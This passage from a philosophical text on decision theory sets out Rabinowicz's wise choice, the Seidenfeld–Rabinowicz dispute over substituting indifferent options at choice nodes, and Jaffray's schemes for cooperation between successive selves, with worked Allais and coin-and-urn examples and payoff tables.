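Rabinowicz (2020), in *Between Sophistication and Resolution*, explains that a wise chooser still reasons backward, but predicts each later choice from her present preferences conditional on being in that situation. The chooser who holds L1 would ask whether she prefers the gamble or the million, supposing that she started with a sure million, planned to keep it and has just learned that eleven tickets remain.

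If she expects to keep the million, she declines to pay the $9,000. If she expects to give in, she pays, just as a sophisticated chooser would. Many people will be unsure. Suppose she thinks there is a chance s that she would take the swap if it came. With the risk function p², not paying is then worth

(1 − 0.01s)² + (0.10s)² = 1 − 0.02s + 0.0101s².

If she is 90% confident in her resolve, s is 0.1 and she would pay up to $1,899 to have the swap withdrawn. She pays the full $9,000 only if she puts her chance of giving in above about 69%. Even a fairly strong will does not protect her completely, since it can still be worth paying a small fee to insure against giving in.

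Rabinowicz also concludes that wise choice can be reduced to sophisticated choice by suitably redescribing the decision problem, but that this reduction has drawbacks and limits.

### Keeping to a plan when nothing speaks against it

The mildest kind of resoluteness is to follow a plan unless one prefers to depart from it. This does not help against the upfront pump or the Allais pumps, in which the chooser comes to prefer another option. It matters for people who are indifferent between options or cannot compare them.

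Suppose someone planned to keep A, turned down B on the way, and must now choose between A and B−, a worse version of B. She has no preference between A and B−. If she keeps to her plan, she avoids ending up with a worse version of something she turned down. Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in her taking B−. Presumably she ruled it out at the start only because B was available and better, and B is no longer available. But he notes that Rabinowicz may not regard keeping to the plan as a requirement. Rabinowicz stresses that a person can rationally expect to keep to it, and that a planner needs only this prediction.

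Rabinowicz and Seidenfeld disagreed over the same assumption about ties. Seidenfeld argued in 1988 that a sophisticated chooser who violates independence also violates a principle of dynamic substitution, under which a plan stays acceptable if one of its moves is replaced by an equally good one. Rabinowicz (1995) illustrates the problem with his own decision tree in a Swedish article, *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*.

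The tree applies to the Allais chooser with risk function r(p) = (p + p²)/2, who prefers $1M to the gamble once the draw has narrowed to tickets 1 to 11. With u($5M) = 1.13, she values the gamble the same as a sure $980,600. She first decides whether to pay $10. If one of tickets 1 to 11 is then drawn, she chooses between the gamble and $1M, or between the gamble and nothing if she has paid. On any other ticket she wins nothing.

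| Plan | Value at the outset |
|---|---|
| Don't pay, then take $1M | 0.0611 |
| Pay $10, then take the gamble | 0.0621 |
| Pay $10, then take $980,600 (if it replaces the gamble) | 0.0599 |

She predicts that she would take the million if she did not pay, so she pays. But she no longer pays if we replace the gamble on the branch where she has paid with $980,600, even though she would find the gamble and the $980,600 equally good at that node.

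She is also certain to regret paying. If none of the eleven tickets comes up, she has lost $10 for nothing. If one does, she would prefer the options she would have had without paying. Rabinowicz suggests that a defender could accept this because the chooser's regret need not last. She may go on to win $5M, which she would not have won without paying because she would have taken the million.

McClennen objected that dynamic substitution begs the question. Anyone with Allais preferences already rejects substitution at chance nodes, as this chooser does when she prefers an 11% chance of the gamble to an 11% chance of $980,600, so it is unclear why she should accept it at choice nodes. Seidenfeld responded with a proof about two plans that are offered alongside something worse and differ only in which of two equally good options the chooser picks at a certain node. Both options are permissible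 at the node, so both plans should be permissible at the start. If her choices follow a single ranking of plans, she must then be indifferent between the two plans.

Rabinowicz replies that whether this works depends on what the chooser expects to do at a tie, and that no such expectation makes the whole proof succeed.

- If she expects to follow whichever plan she has adopted, she can carry out both, but she does not find them equally good. The plan with the gamble is worth 0.0622 and the plan with the $980,600 only 0.0599 (there is no fee in this case).
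- If she treats her later choice as a coin toss, she cannot count on carrying out either plan, so neither is acceptable.
- If a plan need only be one she might carry out, both are acceptable, and both are worth 0.0608, because each leads to an even chance of picking either option. But the value of a plan now depends on what else is available. Without the gamble, the plan to take the $980,600 falls to 0.0599. She then has no reason to accept a fixed ranking of plans, which the rest of the proof needs.

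Seidenfeld (2000), in *Substitution of indifferent options at choice nodes and admissibility*, responded that the proof was meant only for people whose preferences stay stable. He used tie-breaking rules to show that, under backward induction, someone who ranks mixtures of two equally good options differently must stop being indifferent between those options at certain choice nodes. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*, replied by clarifying what preference stability means.

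The dispute matters for wise choice because it bears on a chooser who reliably takes the gamble only because she planned to. If letting her plan decide counts as a change of preference, even this mild resoluteness conflicts with stable preferences. If it does not, she can violate independence, keep her preferences stable and still be guided by her plans.

### Cooperation between successive selves

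In resolute choice as described so far, a person's initial self decides and her later selves obey. Jaffray calls this a dictatorship of the initial self and looks for other ways the selves could cooperate. He admits that explaining why they should cooperate is a fundamental problem, since each has her own view of what is best. But they share some interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another.

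In the least demanding scheme, which he calls justifiable choice, each self promises only that its move will belong to at least one undominated plan. The chooser deletes all other moves and applies ordinary backward induction to what remains. She is then immune to money pumps in Jaffray's sense, because an undominated plan never includes paying to return to an earlier position. For a similar reason, she never pays to avoid information.

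A chooser who is immune to exploitation can still end up worse off, by her own initial valuation, than if she had been exploited. The chooser who starts with L1 would delete the option of paying $9,000, since refusing every offer dominates it. But she would still take the swap if it came, so the exploiter gets nothing and she ends up with L2. At the outset, L2 was worth 0.9901 to her, while paying was worth 0.991.

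She can still follow a dominated plan. Jaffray proves this with an eight-state tree, but a small addition to his coin-and-urn example is enough to show it. Suppose that after taking the bet D and seeing the coin land, the chooser may exchange D for a ticket that pays $103 on yellow if the coin landed heads, or on black if it landed tails, and nothing otherwise.

| Coin | Ball | Keep D | Exchange D | Turn D down, then bet on black after heads, yellow after tails |
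|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Red | $1 | $0 | $2 |
| Heads | Black | $101 | $0 | $102 |
| Heads | Yellow | $1 | $103 | $2 |
| Tails | Red | $1 | $0 | $2 |
| Tails | Black | $1 | $103 | $2 |
| Tails | Yellow | $101 | $0 | $102 |

No plan dominates exchanging D after heads and keeping it after tails, since no other plan pays $103 if the coin lands heads and the ball is yellow. Nor does any plan dominate keeping D after heads and exchanging it after tails. So taking D, keeping it after heads and keeping it after tails each belong to some undominated plan, and none of these moves is deleted. The cautious chooser values the exchange at nothing and keeps D both times. Her plan is worth $34.33 to her, compared with $33.33 for turning D down and then betting on red, but the plan in the last column pays a dollar more than hers in every state.

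### A procedure that avoids dominated plans

The trouble arises because she combines moves from different undominated plans. Jaffray's stronger procedure prevents this.

1. She makes up several sets of probabilities for the states, all of them positive, and uses backward induction to find the plan with the highest expected payoff under each set. No plan found in this way is dominated, because a plan that dominated it would have a higher expected payoff.
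2. She sets aside every move that belongs to none of these plans.
3. She works backward through the rest of the tree using her real valuations. At each node she compares only continuations that one of the plans contains as a whole.

In the coin and urn example, equal probabilities produce the plan in the last column, with an expected payoff of $35.33. Probabilities that make red more likely produce the plan to bet on red both times. She prefers the plan in the last column, so she turns D down. She uses the probabilities only to find candidate plans and need not believe any of them.

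After heads, this plan requires a bet on black, which she then values at $31.33 less than a bet on red. Jaffray doubts that later selves would accept sacrifices of every size, so he also describes a limited version. In it, each self accepts a continuation only if its value is within a fixed amount of the best one she knows to be enforceable. If that amount is below $31.33, the limited version rules out the plan in the last column. In some trees it rules out every undominated plan, and cooperation fails.

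The limit would often apply in the Allais case. To keep the million, the later self must give up about 0.65 units of utility, whereas paying would lower the earlier self's utility by only 0.009. Someone seeking a fair compromise between the two might well let the later self have the gamble.

Jaffray's procedure also requires more computation than sophisticated choice, though much less than comparing every plan. A tree with four rounds, each a coin toss followed by a yes-or-no decision, has more than a billion plans but only 170 choice nodes, which backward induction can settle one at a time. With a hundred sets of probabilities, the procedure's first step requires solving the tree a hundred times, or making 17,000 small decisions. It takes less computation than a full comparison because it looks at only a few of the undominated plans. She ends up with one she likes among those she has generated,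 but a different set of probabilities might have produced a better one.
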